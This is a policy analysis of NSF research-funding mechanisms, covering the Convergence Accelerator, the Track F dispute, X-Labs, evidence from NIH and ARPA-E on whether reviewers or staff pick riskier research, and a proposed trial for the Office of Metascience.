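The Tree of Life teams competed for grants averaging more than $4 million after five days together. In the Convergence Accelerator, which NSF launched in 2019, a team had to work for most of a year before it could apply for a grant that size. NSF gave many teams a small grant, then gave a much larger one to the few that made the best case for continuing. X-Labs, which NSF announced in May 2026, takes a similar approach to funding whole research organizations, with up to $50 million a year for each.

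EAGER and RAISE make it easier for a risky idea to get its first grant, while funding in phases limits how much NSF loses if the idea fails.

### How NSF chose the Accelerator's topics

Teams could apply only on topics that NSF had picked. Each year, according to NSF's *Convergence Accelerator*, the agency asked the public for ideas, paid for workshops on the promising ones and turned a few into "tracks" for its next funding call. The instructions in the Future of Privacy Forum's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshops* required organizers to write a "crisp" report immediately after the workshop, with everything NSF needed to decide whether the topic could become a track.

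The 2019 cohort worked on linked public databases and the future of work. Workshops in the autumn of 2019 led to two tracks, one on quantum technology and one on sharing data and models for AI. Teams in both received their grants about a year later, in September 2020. NSF (2022) told a meeting of universities and companies that the tracks for 2022 included secure use of 5G networks, opportunities for people with disabilities, and food security.

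This gave outsiders a way to influence what NSF funded without knowing a program officer. But a subject needed enough interest to fill a workshop and then a competition, so the Accelerator suited widely recognized problems better than one researcher's odd idea. NSF (2021) called the projects "exploratory, high-risk" in its guide to the first cohort, but said in the program's listing that it wanted tracks with "a high probability of resulting in deliverables". The two aims are compatible if individual teams often fail but each track usually produces something useful.

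### Phase 1: a grant with a curriculum

Under NSF's call for the 2023 cohort, a first-phase team could receive up to $750,000 for 12 months. Nine months went to intensive work and three to activities such as the final pitch. Grants in the 2019 pilot were larger. The MGGG Redistricting Lab's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Phase 1 Selected Work* lists the lab's award for combining census and election data as $962,177. That was probably typical, since NSF spent $41.39 million on the program in fiscal 2019, or about $963,000 for each of the 43 teams.

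Unlike the mechanisms described so far, the Accelerator required every team to follow a set curriculum. NSF's *Sample Curriculum Schedule* (2021) lists the 2021 cohort's first pitch in late October 2021. Frequent sessions followed on designing for users, building rough prototypes, finding partners in other sectors and handling disagreement within a team. Teams also interviewed the people they expected to use their work. Formal proposals for the second phase were due in May 2022, and teams were then coached on pitching before they presented to NSF in June.

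NSF (2021) warned in its call for that cohort that the curriculum would take a lot of time for all partners, including those outside universities. That is a burden for a small company or charity, though companies could apply through a separate contracting route that allowed them to charge a profit.

Teams in a track were meant to share expertise while competing for the same second-phase money, an arrangement NSF calls "coopetition". A team that shares a good idea may help a rival win up to $5 million, so teams have little incentive to share. NSF partly offset this in the pilot by requiring applicants to explain how they would work with other first-phase teams, and by letting teams merge and apply together.

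### The pitch and Phase 2

Only teams that had completed the first phase could apply for the second, which offered up to $5 million over 24 months. In the pilot's second-phase call, NSF said outside reviewers would assess the written proposals as usual, and it invited teams to pitch in person to a panel of experts. Teams funded in the second phase had therefore won two competitions in little more than a year.

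Only eight of the 43 teams that started in 2019 reached the second phase, according to NSF's portfolio guide (2021). That 19% rate was lower than the 26% success rate for all competitive NSF proposals in fiscal 2021, even though these teams had already won one grant. Some of the eight may have been mergers, in which case more than eight of the original teams continued. The 2020 cohort began with 29 teams. In Track F, a part of the 2021 cohort that later became notorious, six of 12 teams advanced.

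Funding all 43 of the 2019 teams for the full three years could have cost NSF about $256 million. By funding them in phases, NSF tried all 43 projects for less than a third of that, spending about $41 million on the first phase and at most $40 million on the second.

NSF still spent about half of that money on the first phase, mostly on teams it then dropped. The expense is worthwhile only if a year's work shows which teams will succeed. It may well for a database or an app, because the team can build a rough version and find out whether anyone wants it. A year is much less likely to settle whether a radical scientific idea is right. After weeks of coaching, teams also gave a live pitch that NSF's reviewers judged, so a persuasive team with a mediocre project had an advantage over an awkward team with a good one.

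### What NSF has measured

NSF's list of evaluations includes one study of the program, a summary report on the 2019, 2020 and 2021 cohorts. The report uses the agency's administrative records to describe applicants, grantees and projects. Readers cannot tell from such records whether the money or the training changed what teams achieved. The list includes no evaluation of the program's outcomes.

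NSF had planned to study part of that question. In its evaluation plan for fiscal 2022, NSF (2021) asked how the Accelerator's training helped researchers develop "new capacities" to meet society's needs, which assumes that the training did help.

The agency also surveyed teams at the end of the year, asking among other things how many people would be using their product directly in three years. Answers ranged from tens to millions. These are the teams' own forecasts, and the teams had strong reasons to be optimistic. NSF may have better data that it has not published. A federal record titled *Evaluation and Monitoring for the National Science Foundation (NSF) Convergence Accelerator* covers collecting information on short-term and long-term results, using a form that expired on June 30, 2026.

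Some teams produced things that people can use. NSF's *Portfolio Past Tracks* describes SCALES, a Northwestern University project that turns court records into information for scholars, officials and the public, and a University of Cincinnati network that helps planners deal with urban flooding. It is not known whether these teams would have done as well with an ordinary grant.

The program's design would have allowed a fairly good test of whether second-phase funding helped teams. Reviewers chose which teams advanced, and those just above and just below the cutoff were probably similar. If the teams just above it did much better over the next five years, the second-phase money would be the likely reason. Each cohort had only a handful of close cases, so NSF would have to combine several cohorts. The comparison would not measure the effect of the first phase, because all the teams compared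 had completed its curriculum.

### Whether the Accelerator still takes new teams

The Accelerator has almost certainly stopped accepting new teams. The last national call seems to have been for the 2023 cohort. In April 2024, NSF announced that it would turn the program into ten regional accelerators, with events running until the fall of 2027. But the TDI Center's *Team Science Curriculum*, by the Michigan State University group that trained the teams, dates the program from 2019 "to its conclusion in 2024". The group sees a similar aim in NSF's newer Tech Accelerators.

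Two web pages could mislead an applicant. NSF's overview still describes yearly calls in the present tense. HigherGov's *NSF Convergence Accelerator* (2025), a copy of a federal listing posted on June 6, 2025, states that NSF accepts proposals at any time, but its archive date was June 7. The listing looks like administrative cleanup rather than a new opportunity. Some teams from the 2023 cohort may still be finishing their second phase.

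### The dispute over Track F

In 2021 NSF opened Track F, "Trust & Authenticity in Communication Systems". NSF gave first-phase grants to 12 teams and then chose six for awards of $5 million each, according to a 2025 article in the conservative magazine The Federalist, *After Trump's Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing*, which cites the House Judiciary Committee. If the first-phase grants were no larger than $750,000, the whole track cost at most $39 million.

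The projects varied a good deal. A team led by Hacks/Hackers, a network of journalists and technologists, developed the Analysis and Response Toolkit for Trust. George Washington University ran Expert Voices Together, which supported journalists and other experts facing harassment online. Meedan, a nonprofit that builds tools for fact-checkers, used AI to track claims spreading online.

Republicans in Congress came to see the track as government-funded censorship. Senator Joni Ernst criticized NSF's spending in a December 2022 report. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, questioned NSF's director at a hearing and afterwards demanded records of the grants. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Demands Answers on Taxpayer-Funded Censorship* accuses NSF of spending tens of millions of dollars on universities that were building online censorship tools.

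The House Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government went further in a report in early 2024. It named grants to institutions including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Michigan, according to the committee's *Biden's AI plan to censor you revealed*. The subcommittee's main charge was that the teams were making AI tools that "can be used by governments and Big Tech to shape public opinion", quoted in The College Fix's *NSF paid universities to develop AI censorship tools for social media*. It also accused NSF of trying to hide the work from politicians and the press.

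Some of its most damaging evidence came from Meedan's own pitch to NSF. According to The Washington Times (2024), the team told NSF it was monitoring 750,000 blogs and media articles a day and collecting data from the major social media platforms. Its slides listed "undermining trust in the mainstream media" as a kind of misinformation and gave a criticism of the New York Times's coverage of hate crimes as an example. In November 2022, Meedan's research director described his "dream world" of a much larger network in an email to an NSF official.

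#### The replies

In an August 2023 response to Ernst, NSF (2023) explained that Track F came from the program's normal process for finding ideas and an NSF-funded workshop on inauthentic behavior online. It described the toolkit project as one of many that had to develop a proof of concept, talk to users and compete for further money. The response answers any suggestion that officials invented the topic in secret, but not whether the tools could be used to suppress lawful speech, which became the main accusation the following year.

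The researchers had described their aims quite differently than their critics did. Cruz's letter, reproduced in Vote Smart's *Sen. Cruz Demands Answers on Taxpayer-Funded Censorship*, includes a description of the George Washington University project as a system that "supports journalists and other experts facing online abuse and harassment". Helping someone cope with threats does not remove anyone's posts, so the accusation of censorship is weak in that case.

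The accusation is stronger against Meedan. Its tool tracks claims, and only a platform can delete a post from its own site. But a platform or a government could act on a list of suspect claims, and Americans are entitled to criticize a newspaper's coverage. Congress had good reason to ask whether the government should pay people to put such criticism on a list of misinformation. The subcommittee went too far in treating a tool that someone might misuse as if its purpose were censorship.

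#### What happened in 2025

The Federalist reported in April 2025 that several of the tools had disappeared from the internet since President Trump's election. Websites often vanish when a project's funding ends, and that may be what happened here, though the headline implies that the tools' makers were hiding them. The teams pitched for their second-phase grants in June 2022, and those grants normally lasted two years, so most of the money was due to run out around the second half of 2024.

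Later that April, NSF announced that it would not support research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe on protected speech, and it cancelled hundreds of grants that spring. It is unclear whether these included any Track F awards. Few Track F awards would have had much money left by then, unless NSF had extended them.

#### Phases do not reduce political risk

Track F went well by the Accelerator's own standards. The topic came through a public process, reviewers assessed the teams twice, and half the teams won second-phase grants. None of this protected the program when its subject became a partisan issue, because the phases test only whether a project works and whether people will use it. Evidence that powerful organizations might use the tools strengthened the critics' case.

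Grouping grants into a track also makes them easier for opponents to attack. Twelve grants on online misinformation might have attracted little notice if they had been scattered among different programs. Under one title they looked like a government campaign, and a bad slide from one team could discredit all the others. NSF had also pushed teams to promise national-scale impact, which helps in a pitch, and those promises were on record when Congress asked for documents.

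NSF can still fund such subjects openly. Misinformation was an unusual case because the research touched directly on what citizens may say, but a track on AI safety could face similar attacks if one party came to see the subject as a pretext for controlling companies. NSF could reduce this risk by inviting likely critics to the workshops that shape a track and by ruling out in advance the uses they fear most. A single EAGER grant is less exposed to such attacks, but it also has fewer outside reviewers whom NSF can cite in its defense.

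### X-Labs: funding organizations instead of projects

NSF announced X-Labs on May 14, 2026, with a plan to spend $1.5 billion over ten years. Under the plan, independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs would solve specific scientific problems and receive money as they reached agreed milestones. NSF wants them to develop "platform technologies", meaning tools that make many other discoveries possible. Its examples include the internet and the polymerase chain reaction, which laboratories use to copy DNA.

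Think tanks had been discussing the idea. *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, from rebuilding.tech, proposed 20 such labs by 2026, each with $10 million to $50 million a year from existing federal research budgets. The idea also resembles the focused research organization, a temporary team with its own staff and a single technical goal, which philanthropists have funded. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) credits these organizations with the largest map yet of how drugs interact with their targets and a 27-fold cut in the cost of studying proteins. FAS has long promoted the model, so its list of successes is not an independent evaluation.

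Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, told Ruiz that NSF could "bet on teams rather than bet on projects" (*A New Model for Science Funding*, 2026). An ordinary grant pays for a plan that a professor carries out alongside teaching and other research. An X-Lab's leaders must be working on it full-time by the start of its first main phase, and they can change their technical approach without asking a university.

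NSF's $1.5 billion budget for the labs, spread evenly over ten years, is $150 million a year. That is enough for three labs at $50 million a year each, or 15 at $10 million. Even 15 would be fewer than envisaged in the think-tank proposal.

#### Phases and milestones

The terms below for X-Labs come from the master solicitation that NSF issued in 2026. Those for the Accelerator are from its later cohorts.

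| Stage | Duration | Maximum NSF funding | What decides whether a team continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator phase 1 | 12 months | $750,000 | Written proposal and pitch |
| Accelerator phase 2 | 24 months | $5 million | NSF funding ends |
| X-Labs phase 0 | 9 to 12 months | $1.5 million | Review of plans and completed milestones |
| X-Labs phase 1 | 24 to 36 months | $50 million a year | Progress on technical milestones |
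| X-Labs phase 2 | Variable | Not specified | NSF may offer a phase 3 |

During phase 0, a team prepares to become an independent organization. It writes plans for its governance, security and intellectual property, proposes milestones for the next phase and draws up three budgets (small, medium and large) to show NSF what extra money would buy. It should also make some technical progress. Russell described the aim as "Take us from disbelief to doubt," a phrase from the Pentagon's research agency.

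Funding rises far more steeply after phase 0 of an X-Lab than it does between phases of the Accelerator. A second-phase Accelerator grant could be about seven times as large as the first, while a full-size X-Lab could receive $150 million over three years, 100 times its phase 0 award. The small initial awards let NSF screen many teams cheaply. But nine months of mostly organizational work will produce limited evidence about whether a difficult technology is feasible, so NSF will have to rely heavily on the quality of the people and their plans when it makes its largest commitment.

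The main safeguard afterwards is that NSF pays for a milestone only once it accepts the evidence that the team has met it. "Reporting" milestones, such as quarterly reports, provide a modest regular income. "Progress" milestones have measurable technical targets and should account for substantially more of the money.

Teams may propose easy targets to be sure of getting paid. NSF has tried to prevent this by asking for high-risk milestones, allowing teams to renegotiate them and stating that a team can miss some and still qualify for phase 2. But a team still loses income when it misses a milestone, so a lab with full-time salaries to pay may become cautious. How NSF handles the first few failures will probably matter more than the wording of the rules.

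#### Independence from a parent institution

NSF set an unusually strict test of independence for X-Labs. An X-Lab should be able to make research and organizational decisions in "days not weeks", control its own hiring and spending, and own the intellectual property it produces. A parent university should have no veto over any of these and should not share a board with the lab. A university may still host a team during phase 0, before it has set up its own organization.

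NSF softened the test before a public webinar in June 2026. The agency renamed it an "assessment", and an official described it as "not a set of bright-line rules", according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. The change can also hurt applicants, since a team that meets every listed condition can still fail for a reason NSF did not list.

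R&D World also criticized NSF for not having written the phase 1 selection criteria when phase 0 proposals were nearly due. The solicitation partly answers this, because NSF promised to give teams criteria similar to those for phase 0 by the time phase 0 began. The uncertainty about intellectual property is more serious, because a university has to decide whether to host a team that may soon leave with its staff and inventions. NSF officials said in the webinar that they expected teams to propose the terms.

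#### How selection differs from ordinary review

An X-Labs application begins with a written proposal of up to eight pages. Evaluators score it on the team's qualifications and structure and on the clarity and ambition of its mission, weighting the two about equally. NSF then invites the best teams to give an online presentation and submit slides, a budget and a milestone plan. At that stage it disregards the written proposal, so a team must make its whole case again.

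Outside experts have a guaranteed role only in the second round, when leading specialists, including federal employees and people from outside government, each write their own assessment. An NSF technical team ranks the applicants, and an agreements officer, who is responsible for the contract, chooses among them with the overall balance in mind. For the first round, the solicitation mentions NSF evaluation teams but does not require outside reviewers, so NSF could eliminate most applicants without outside advice.

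X-Labs therefore replaces both the program officer's recommendation and the two usual criteria. About half the evaluation concerns the people and how they will organize themselves. That could help a strong team with a strange idea, but it could also favor, over newcomers, people with a "record of success", which NSF asks evaluators to look for.

X-Labs awards also take a different legal form, the "other transaction", which is neither a grant nor a standard procurement contract. This lets NSF negotiate terms with each team and pay by results, but it gives applicants less certainty than the published rules for an EAGER or a RAISE, which are much the same for everyone.

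Citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot hold senior positions on a project, even if they have a second nationality. NSF also excludes incremental improvements, projects mainly meant to build data centers or testbeds, and technologies that already attract substantial private investment. An organization can lead at most two proposals on each topic.

#### Topics and the first teams

As with the Accelerator, proposals have to fit a topic NSF has chosen. The first two topics, in May 2026, were scientific instruments for sensing and imaging, and components for connecting quantum systems. On September 16, NSF announced three more, including "From Sequence to Function", which is about designing proteins and genomes that behave predictably, and "Computation at the Limit of Physics", which is about developing computers that use far less energy.

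The remaining topic was originally called "Artificial Intelligence for Physical Systems", but by early December NSF was listing it as "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems". It covers AI that senses and acts in the physical world, such as robots and networks of sensors. University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative* lists swarming, learning without an internet connection and robots with biological parts as examples of suitable work, and national defense as one possible use. Written proposals are due on January 7, 2027.

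According to the university's summary, teams working on proteins and genomes must assess dangerous modifications and plan how to prevent harm. The summary includes no comparable requirement for AI, though the full announcement may. A lab designing swarms of robots that keep operating after losing contact with their controllers seems to need such a plan at least as much.

By early December 2026, NSF had not announced any selected teams or said how many it would choose. It had expected phase 0 for the first two topics to begin that month.

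## Evidence on whether staff discretion selects riskier or better research

The argument for letting NSF staff approve grants without a panel depends on three claims: panels penalize risky research, staff choose more of it when they can, and the research they choose turns out better. Each could be true without the others. For example, staff might fund riskier projects than panels do, and nearly all of those projects might fail. There is fairly good evidence on how panels treat risky research, less on what staff choose, and very little on whether the research they choose turns out better.

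### Whether panels penalize risk

The largest study, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025), covers medical research. It tracked whether each of about 103,000 grant periods funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2015 led to a renewal. All were R01s, NIH's standard grant for a scientist with an independent laboratory. Outside scientists score renewal applications, and NIH mostly funds them in order of score. Stone cited the study in his September 2026 letter announcing NSF's experiments with other kinds of review.

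The study uses four measures of a project's risk, all based on the papers it produced. Overall, 45% of the grant periods led to renewal. The table shows how much lower the renewal rate was for the riskiest tenth on each measure than for the safest tenth, after adjusting for differences in the researchers, their institutions and the panels.

| Measure | What counts as risky | Gap in renewal rate |
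|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Some papers are heavily cited and others barely cited | 9.5 percentage points |
| Disruption | Later researchers cite a paper but ignore the work it built on | 11.1 points |
| Pivoting | The researcher combines topics they had not combined in the previous five years | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | The papers combine topics that no comparable grantee had proposed to combine | 4.0 points |

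The measures are based on different information but show an effect in the same direction, so a flaw in one is unlikely to explain the result. The gaps remained after adjusting for how much the researchers had published and in which journals, though some shrank. The penalty was larger for researchers with their first R01 than for established ones.

Azoulay and Greenblatt also measured novelty, as the share of topic combinations that had entered the medical literature within the previous three years. Grants with more novel papers were more likely to be renewed, and the increase was about as large as the decrease for riskier grants. This matters for EAGER because a new idea that will almost certainly work may do well in panel review, so the argument for bypassing a panel is strongest for ideas that may well fail.

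The study has two main weaknesses. First, it measures risk from the papers of the previous grant period, not from the renewal proposal that the panel read. A grant that produced both celebrated and ignored papers counts as risky, but a panel may simply have noticed that some of the work was poor. Second, the data do not distinguish researchers who failed to win a renewal from those who never applied for one, and someone who has moved to a new subject might prefer to apply for a new grant. The study's evidence that most grantees applied is that the 2015 renewal rate in its sample, 36%, was close to NIH's success rate for renewal applications, 35%. This is weaker evidence that grantees who changed direction applied.

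Funders may be right to demand more of risky proposals. Azoulay and Greenblatt tested this by looking at what the renewed grants produced. If panels hold risky work to a higher standard, the risky projects that pass should do better than the safe ones. Inventors cited papers from the riskier renewed grants more often in their patents, though for extreme outcomes this reversed after adjusting for earlier productivity. The test is suggestive, but it compares averages, so a few very successful projects could raise the average for risky grants even if the borderline ones were no better than the safe proposals that panels preferred.

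The penalty could be smaller at NSF, where program officers have more freedom to depart from a panel's ranking than under NIH's funding by score. It could also be larger for the ideas that EAGER and RAISE are meant to support, because the renewal panels in the study were judging scientists who had already won a grant for the work. The study leaves out projects that NIH rejected at the start. Azoulay suggested in a 2023 Brookings policy proposal that NIH use its records of unsuccessful applications to look for a penalty at that earlier stage.

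Panels may also be more cautious than their members. Agencies often average the reviewers' scores, which favors a proposal that everyone likes moderately over one that divides opinion. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked biomedical researchers to choose between proposals with different sets of scores and found that their choices differed systematically from those that averaging would produce. If averaging causes much of the problem, NSF could keep outside review and change how it combines scores, for example through its plan to let single reviewers champion a proposal.

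### What program directors chose at ARPA-E

An evaluator can learn whether staff choose differently from reviewers only at an agency that collects reviewers' scores but lets staff ignore them, such as the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy. ARPA-E hires technical experts as program directors for three-year terms. Each designs a program around a technical goal, such as cheaper batteries for electric cars, and recommends which proposals to fund. Outside experts score every full proposal from 1 to 5, but the agency's head nearly always follows the program director's recommendation.

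Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, analyzed 1,216 proposals submitted to ARPA-E from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency chose 31%. For each program, they identified the proposals that would have won if the agency had funded the same number in order of average reviewer score. Of 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% would not have been funded this way. The figure would have been about 69% if program directors had ignored the scores completely, so directors paid some attention to reviewers but often overruled them.

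Between two proposals with the same average score, directors tended to prefer the one that reviewers disagreed about more. A one-point increase in the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread, raised the chance of funding by about 14 percentage points. That is a very large increase, since the average standard deviation was only 0.74. A more typical difference of half a point would raise the chance by about seven percentage points.

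The effect of disagreement lost statistical significance when Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews. The preference for proposals with at least one very high score held up better. Directors seem to have looked for at least one enthusiastic reviewer and been fairly willing to overlook a critical one.

ARPA-E's program directors also favored proposals that reviewers called "creative", even after the study accounted for review scores. But the word appeared in only 2% of reviews and was one of 15 the study tested, so this result could be partly luck. The word "risky" had no clear effect on directors' choices after the same adjustment. Reviewers who used it gave higher scores on average, perhaps because ARPA-E had asked for high-risk ideas. This suggests an agency can make outside reviewers more tolerant of risk by telling them what it wants.

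Disagreement among reviewers is an imperfect sign of risk. Reviewers may disagree because one of them misunderstood the proposal or worked in the wrong field, and ARPA-E staff told the researchers that they sometimes discounted reviews for that reason. The study therefore shows that directors chose projects that reviewers disagreed about more, which is only indirect evidence that they chose projects more likely to fail.

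ARPA-E is most comparable to NSF's ordinary grants, where a program officer can also overrule reviewers whose comments are on file. An officer considering an EAGER may have no outside reviews at all, so there may be no reviewer who strongly favors the proposal. ARPA-E's directors also have less reason to be careful, because they leave after a few years and cannot build a career at the agency on safe choices. Under EAGER's forerunner, NSF program officers used only a small part of the money they could have spent on unreviewed grants, which suggests that staff need more than permission to take risks.

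### Whether the riskier research turned out better

Goldstein and Kearney compared finished projects that reviewers' scores would have excluded with those the scores would have let through, and found little difference. After adjusting for program, award size and organization type, the low-scoring projects were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have produced a publication, 2.6 points more likely to have led to a patent application and 3.1 points more likely to have attracted investment or made some other progress toward the market.

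None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out important ones. The 95% confidence interval for publications runs from about 20 percentage points lower to nine points higher, a wide range given that only 45% of all the projects had published anything. For patent applications, it runs from about 20 points lower to 25 higher. One result did go against the directors, since projects with a particularly harsh critic were 14 points less likely to have led to a patent application. But the study made 15 such comparisons, so one or two would probably look at least weakly significant by chance.

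Even with a larger sample, the comparison also could not show whether program directors chose better than reviewers, because directors had chosen every project in it, including the high-scoring ones. Answering that question would require results from high-scoring proposals that directors turned down, and ARPA-E did not fund those. The outcomes were also early, since even the oldest projects had started only about six years before the data ended. The paper discloses that Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded. The study does make it less likely that overruling reviewers leads to obvious waste.

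#### NIH's New Innovator awards

NIH's New Innovator award supports unusual, high-risk projects by early-career scientists. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research center that advises the federal government, compared people who won it in fiscal 2007 to 2009 with 115 scientists who received their first R01 in the same years (Tinkle et al., 2016, *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health Director's New Innovator Award Program*). The researchers matched the two groups on gender, earlier publications, type of degree and institution, research area and award year, then surveyed both groups and asked senior scientists to judge their work.

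The senior scientists rated the New Innovators' research as more innovative and riskier. The New Innovator grants produced fewer papers, which took longer to come out but received more citations and appeared in more prominent journals. The evaluation's executive summary gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

The higher citation rate is weak evidence of better research because the matching did not make the groups fully alike. New Innovators were already publishing in more prominent journals before the award. The two groups had similar citation rates when the evaluators counted all the papers each scientist published after the award, not just those the grant funded. The senior scientists also mostly judged papers that the grantees had supplied, presumably their best ones. More than a third of the New Innovators had won no new R01 when the study ended, but that was only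 one to three years after their grants ended.

The New Innovator comparison is hard to apply to NSF mainly because NIH uses outside reviewers to help choose the recipients. The comparison shows that a separate competition for risky ideas can attract and fund riskier work, which is consistent with what NSF's evaluators found for INSPIRE, but it cannot show that staff would choose better than a panel. If anything, it suggests that NSF could get some of EAGER's benefits from a competition in which reviewers know that failure is acceptable.

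#### Evidence from NSF's own awards

The most direct evidence on EAGER would come from comparing its awards with standard NSF grants in the same field on measures such as novelty and citations. NSF's public award database already contains much of the necessary information, including abstracts.

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, show how part of such a comparison could work. They used the titles and abstracts of 8,715 NSF education awards made between 1990 and 2020 to measure how much each award differed in meaning from earlier ones in the same division. They linked the awards to about 84,500 papers by the lead researchers and compared researchers who had just received a first award with others who would receive one later.

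Researchers published more after winning an award, but their papers did not attract more citations on average and often attracted fewer. More novel projects did not do consistently better or worse than others. The study does not compare EAGER with standard awards, although its data include the type of award. It also covers only education research, where a successful project may improve how algebra is taught but attract few citations. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that NSF will get more influential research merely by choosing more unusual proposals.

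### Why NSF's mechanisms are hard to evaluate

Evaluators could compare Convergence Accelerator teams just above and just below the funding cutoff. They cannot do this for EAGER or RAISE, because no panel scores the proposals and there is no cutoff. The ARPA-E study was possible because the agency paid for reviews that its directors could ignore.

Comparing funded with rejected proposals would not help much either. Outside the social sciences, NSF rejected only 15 EAGER proposals in fiscal 2021, because most of the selection happens at the outline stage. An officer may discourage a researcher in a phone call that leaves no record. Evaluators therefore cannot tell whether officers picked the riskiest ideas they heard or the safest.

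Even where records exist, outsiders can rarely use them. The Good Science Project's *Why Federal Science Agencies Should Share More Data* reports that very few scholars have obtained data on unsuccessful proposals, reviewers' opinions or the internal reviews that staff write. NSF has reason to be careful, because a rejected proposal may contain an idea that its author still hopes to pursue. But FAS's *Unlocking Federal Grant Data To Inform Evidence-Based Science Funding* argues that other sectors already share sensitive data responsibly. For EAGER, sharing data would help only if NSF first recorded every outline and the officer's answer to it.

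### How many awards a comparison needs

High-risk funding is meant to produce a few great successes, and the rates of rare events are hard to compare. If 1% of projects chosen by panels and 2% of those chosen by staff led to a breakthrough, the difference would matter a great deal, but a study would need a large sample to detect it.

Evaluators usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The standard formula for the number of awards needed in each group, n, is:

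n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-alarm rate and power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two breakthrough rates. With rates of 1% and 2%:

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The expected number of breakthroughs would then be about 23 in one group and 46 in the other. With only 200 awards in each group, the expected numbers would be two and four, and chance could easily reverse the order.

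The next table applies the same formula to more common kinds of success. The last column shows how long NSF would take to make one group's awards at EAGER's fiscal 2021 rate of 283 a year.

| Success rates compared | Awards needed in each group | Years of EAGER awards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 8 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 4 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 1.5 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 0.7 |

NSF made 2,024 EAGER awards in five of the years since 2009, so the total since then is probably more than 2,300. Evaluators could therefore compare past EAGERs with similar standard grants now. But they could not rule out that program officers had chosen better researchers or more promising subjects, and a large sample would not remove this bias. It would also be difficult to agree on what counts as a breakthrough. RAISE makes too few awards for such a comparison. At the rate of INSPIRE's first year, when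 it made 40 awards, it would take nearly 60 years to accumulate one group of 2,300.

A more practical study would use an outcome that every project has, such as experts' ratings of its results. It would need fewer awards, but average ratings can hide rare breakthroughs, since a portfolio with one revolutionary project and 99 failures would score badly.

### A trial NSF could run

NSF could test staff discretion by having both program officers and a panel judge the same proposals. It would issue a themed call for short, exploratory projects. The program officers and the panel would each choose which proposals to fund, without seeing the other's choices. NSF would fund the proposals that both chose, reject those that neither chose, and use a lottery to allocate the remaining money among those that only one chose.

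Suppose 1,000 researchers apply and NSF can afford 250 grants. Staff and the panel each choose 250 proposals and agree on 125 of them, roughly the rate of agreement at ARPA-E. NSF funds those 125, which leaves 125 grants for the 125 proposals that only staff chose and the 125 that only the panel chose. The lottery funds about 62 from each group. Several years later, experts rate the results without knowing who chose each project.

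With about 62 projects on each side, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, or one point on a ten-point scale if ratings have a standard deviation of two points. Detecting a difference of 0.6 points would take about 175 funded projects on each side and about 2,800 proposals, which NSF could collect over several rounds.

If the average grant were $200,000, the smaller trial would cost about $50 million, close to what NSF probably spent on EAGER in fiscal 2021. The grants would pay for real research, so the added burden would mainly be reviewers' and applicants' time. With three reviews each, 1,000 proposals would require 3,000 reviews. NSF could reduce this work by limiting proposals to a few pages, as Stone has already suggested for the agency's new short grants.

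The lottery would also leave about 125 disputed proposals unfunded by chance alone. NSF could track the researchers who submitted them to learn how many pursued their ideas anyway, a figure missing from the evaluation of EAGER's forerunner. If most did, the grants would make less difference than their results suggest.

Applicants in the trial would know a panel might read their proposals, so some might hold back their strangest ideas. The trial would measure how staff choose, but not whether researchers propose bolder work when they expect staff alone to decide. NSF could study that separately by recruiting interested researchers and randomly telling half of them, truthfully, that no panel will see their proposals. Experts could then rate how bold each half's proposals are.

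If the senior officials who approve awards rejected some of the lottery's winners, the two groups would no longer be comparable. NSF would therefore need those officials to approve the whole list of disputed proposals before the draw.

### What the Office of Metascience has said it will test

NSF now has an office that could run such a trial. NSF announced on October 8, 2026 that its new Office of Metascience would try out new ways of reviewing and funding research and study how scientists react to them. It promised to share the experiments and findings with universities, companies and philanthropists, and said it would soon advertise for someone to lead the office. NSF's *Office of Metascience (OD/OMS)* page adds that the office will study existing practices, which could include EAGER and RAISE, as well as new ones.

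NSF plans to build the experiments it promised in August, including changes to review methods, into many of its new funding calls. It wants to know whether the changes improve the "quality and ambition of scientific results", a harder question than how researchers respond. In September, Stone added "distributed review", in which applicants typically review one another's proposals, and new measures of novelty to the ideas NSF wants to test.

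A comparison of staff decisions with panel decisions would fit under review methods, but neither Stone's letter nor the October announcement proposes one. The trials NSF has described mostly concern better ways to use outside reviewers. They could still affect EAGER, because program officers will have less reason to avoid panels if a new voting rule leads panels to fund ideas they used to reject.

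NSF also plans to work on metascience with UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder. Joint trials could provide larger samples if both agencies use the same design.

Outside researchers disagree about whether the office is a good idea. The think tank IFP (2026) argued in July that agencies need teams of this kind because most proposals for improving science funding lack strong evidence. Mary Feeney, a former director of NSF's program on the science of science, told Zhang that many people at the agency probably favor such an office but that it must be independent and trusted. Berna Devezer of the University of Idaho opposes the office outright, arguing that science is too complex and varied "to optimize with a central lever" (quoted in Curry 2026, *Meta Morsels 4*).

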